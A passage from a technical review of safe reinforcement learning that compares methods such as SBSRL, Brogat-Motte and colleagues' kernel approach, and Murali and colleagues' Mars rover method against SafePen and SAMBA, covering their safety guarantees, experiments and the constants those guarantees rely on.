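where $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from the GP, with its mean set to zero, stays within $\zeta$ of zero. Suppose $B=2$, $\delta=0.05$ and this probability is 5%. A pendulum with two state dimensions then needs about 65,000 functions and a cart-pole with four needs about 1.4 billion. These figures are optimistic, because the safety limit has to be tightened by an amount proportional to $\zeta$ and to the square of the trial length. A long trial needs a very small $\zeta$, which makes the probability much lower than 5%.

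The experiments used 30 functions. In five runs each on the simulated pendulum and cart-pole, SBSRL reached nearly optimal performance without exceeding its cost limits. A version that applied the limits only to the GP's mean exceeded them on both tasks, so accounting for uncertainty helped. The main runs drew a fresh model error at every step, a shortcut that the proof does not cover. In a separate comparison, keeping the functions fixed throughout learning led to no violations, while redrawing them after each trial led to small ones on the cart-pole.

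The method also learned on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. The controller ran 60 times a second and used 45 input numbers, too many for a GP here, so five neural networks replaced it. The proof again does not cover this change. Learning began with recordings of real driving. Over three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its cost limit. A version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher collision costs.

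The guarantee of "safety throughout learning" limits only the *average* safety cost of each policy, so a policy can meet the limit and still cause rare disasters. "High probability" refers to the chance that every policy meets this limit. SOOPER's guarantee has the same form.

### Learning which actions are safe

Brogat-Motte and colleagues learn the probability of safety directly. The learner runs a controller several times with one choice of its adjustable settings $\theta$, estimates how often the machine is safe at a given time, and uses kernel regression to predict this probability for other settings and times. The formula for the prediction's uncertainty has the same form as the GP variance. A new setting is allowed only if the lower bound on its predicted probability of safety meets the requirement and the machine is likely to end where it can be reset. The learner tries the allowed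 setting whose prediction is most uncertain.

The method needs one setting that is known to be safe and one that allows a reset. If the machine always starts in a safe, resettable state, time zero meets both requirements, and the learner can begin with very short runs and gradually extend them. The test used a simulated two-dimensional system with random disturbances.

This guarantee applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole trial can be much higher. SafePen's check instead covers the whole trial.

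Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, reduce the computing time by replacing the GP with a weighted average of nearby measurements. They assume that safety changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If a place is safe by a margin of 0.2 and $L$ is 0.08, everywhere within 2.5 units is also safe. The learner enters a new place only if it can get back. Adding a measurement takes the same time however much data there is, unlike with an exact GP.

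Murali and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with real elevation data from Mars, in which a rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 29 degrees on a grid of 40 by 40 cells. Their method had no violations and needed 0.79 seconds of computing for exploration, while an earlier GP method had one violation and needed 10.73 seconds. They also report that their method certified 1,979 safe states and the GP method 674, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so the first figure cannot be a count of distinct cells.

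The method takes less computing time than its GP counterpart, but it expands its safe region more cautiously and needs more steps. It also assumes a finite grid on which the effect of every move is known, so it could not learn to control the pendulum. $L$ is as much of a guess as $B$. Murali and colleagues set $L$ to 0.08 for a randomly generated grid and kept the same value for Mars, where the terrain may change more sharply.

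### Comparison with SafePen and SAMBA

| Method | Safe start | What it limits | State dimensions reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePen | Not needed | Predicted risk of a violation in each trial | 8 |
| SAMBA | Not needed | CVaR of safety cost in the learned model | 7 observed numbers on two tasks |
| Online GP learning | Stabilising controller and linear model | Probability of ever leaving the limits | 3 |
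| Shielding | Backup controller and a region it never leaves | Probability of a violation in each trial | 4, or 11 with the backup always in control |
| SBSRL | Policy that is safe under all initially plausible dynamics | Average safety cost of each policy | 4 with a GP |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | One safe setting and one that allows a reset | Probability of being unsafe at each moment | 2 |
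| Murali and colleagues | Known safe cells | Probability of ever entering an unsafe cell | 2 |

Only the last five have proofs about the real machine.

Sample counts are harder to compare because the tasks and stopping rules differ. SafePen used at most 15 trials of 50 steps at the road junction, and SAMBA used 1,600 samples on the pendulum. Online GP learning collected 3,400 samples on its two-dimensional system, though most of the improvement in coverage came within the first 1,000. The shielded learner learned the cart-pole task more than ten times faster than the model-free methods. Learning with a guarantee does not clearly need far more data, but the certified methods also started with more knowledge.

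### Guessed constants and tolerated harm

The strongest objection to SAMBA from this line of work is SAMBA's own pendulum result, in which the final policy spent 15% of its time in the forbidden band. If entering that band would break something, a method that starts from a safe controller is clearly preferable.

One argument for SAMBA is that the guarantees depend on constants nobody knows, and that experiments often depart from the conditions of the proofs, as SBSRL's did by using only 30 sampled functions. The shield and the GP method in the Mars test both had violations despite their guarantees. SAMBA has no guarantee for the real machine, so its users know to expect violations.

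Overestimating the constants would restore the guarantee in principle, but the machine might then barely explore, as SOOPER's penalty weight shows. In practice, users choose constants that allow some learning, so the proof gives them reason to expect safety but doesn't guarantee it.

Much of the protection in these experiments seems to come from the starting controller, most clearly for the hopping robot. The controller is reliable near the machine's resting point even if the GP is wrong, and the risk begins when the learner moves further away. Most of these methods require such a controller. Without one, SafePen or SAMBA is more practical for a machine that can survive a few violations.
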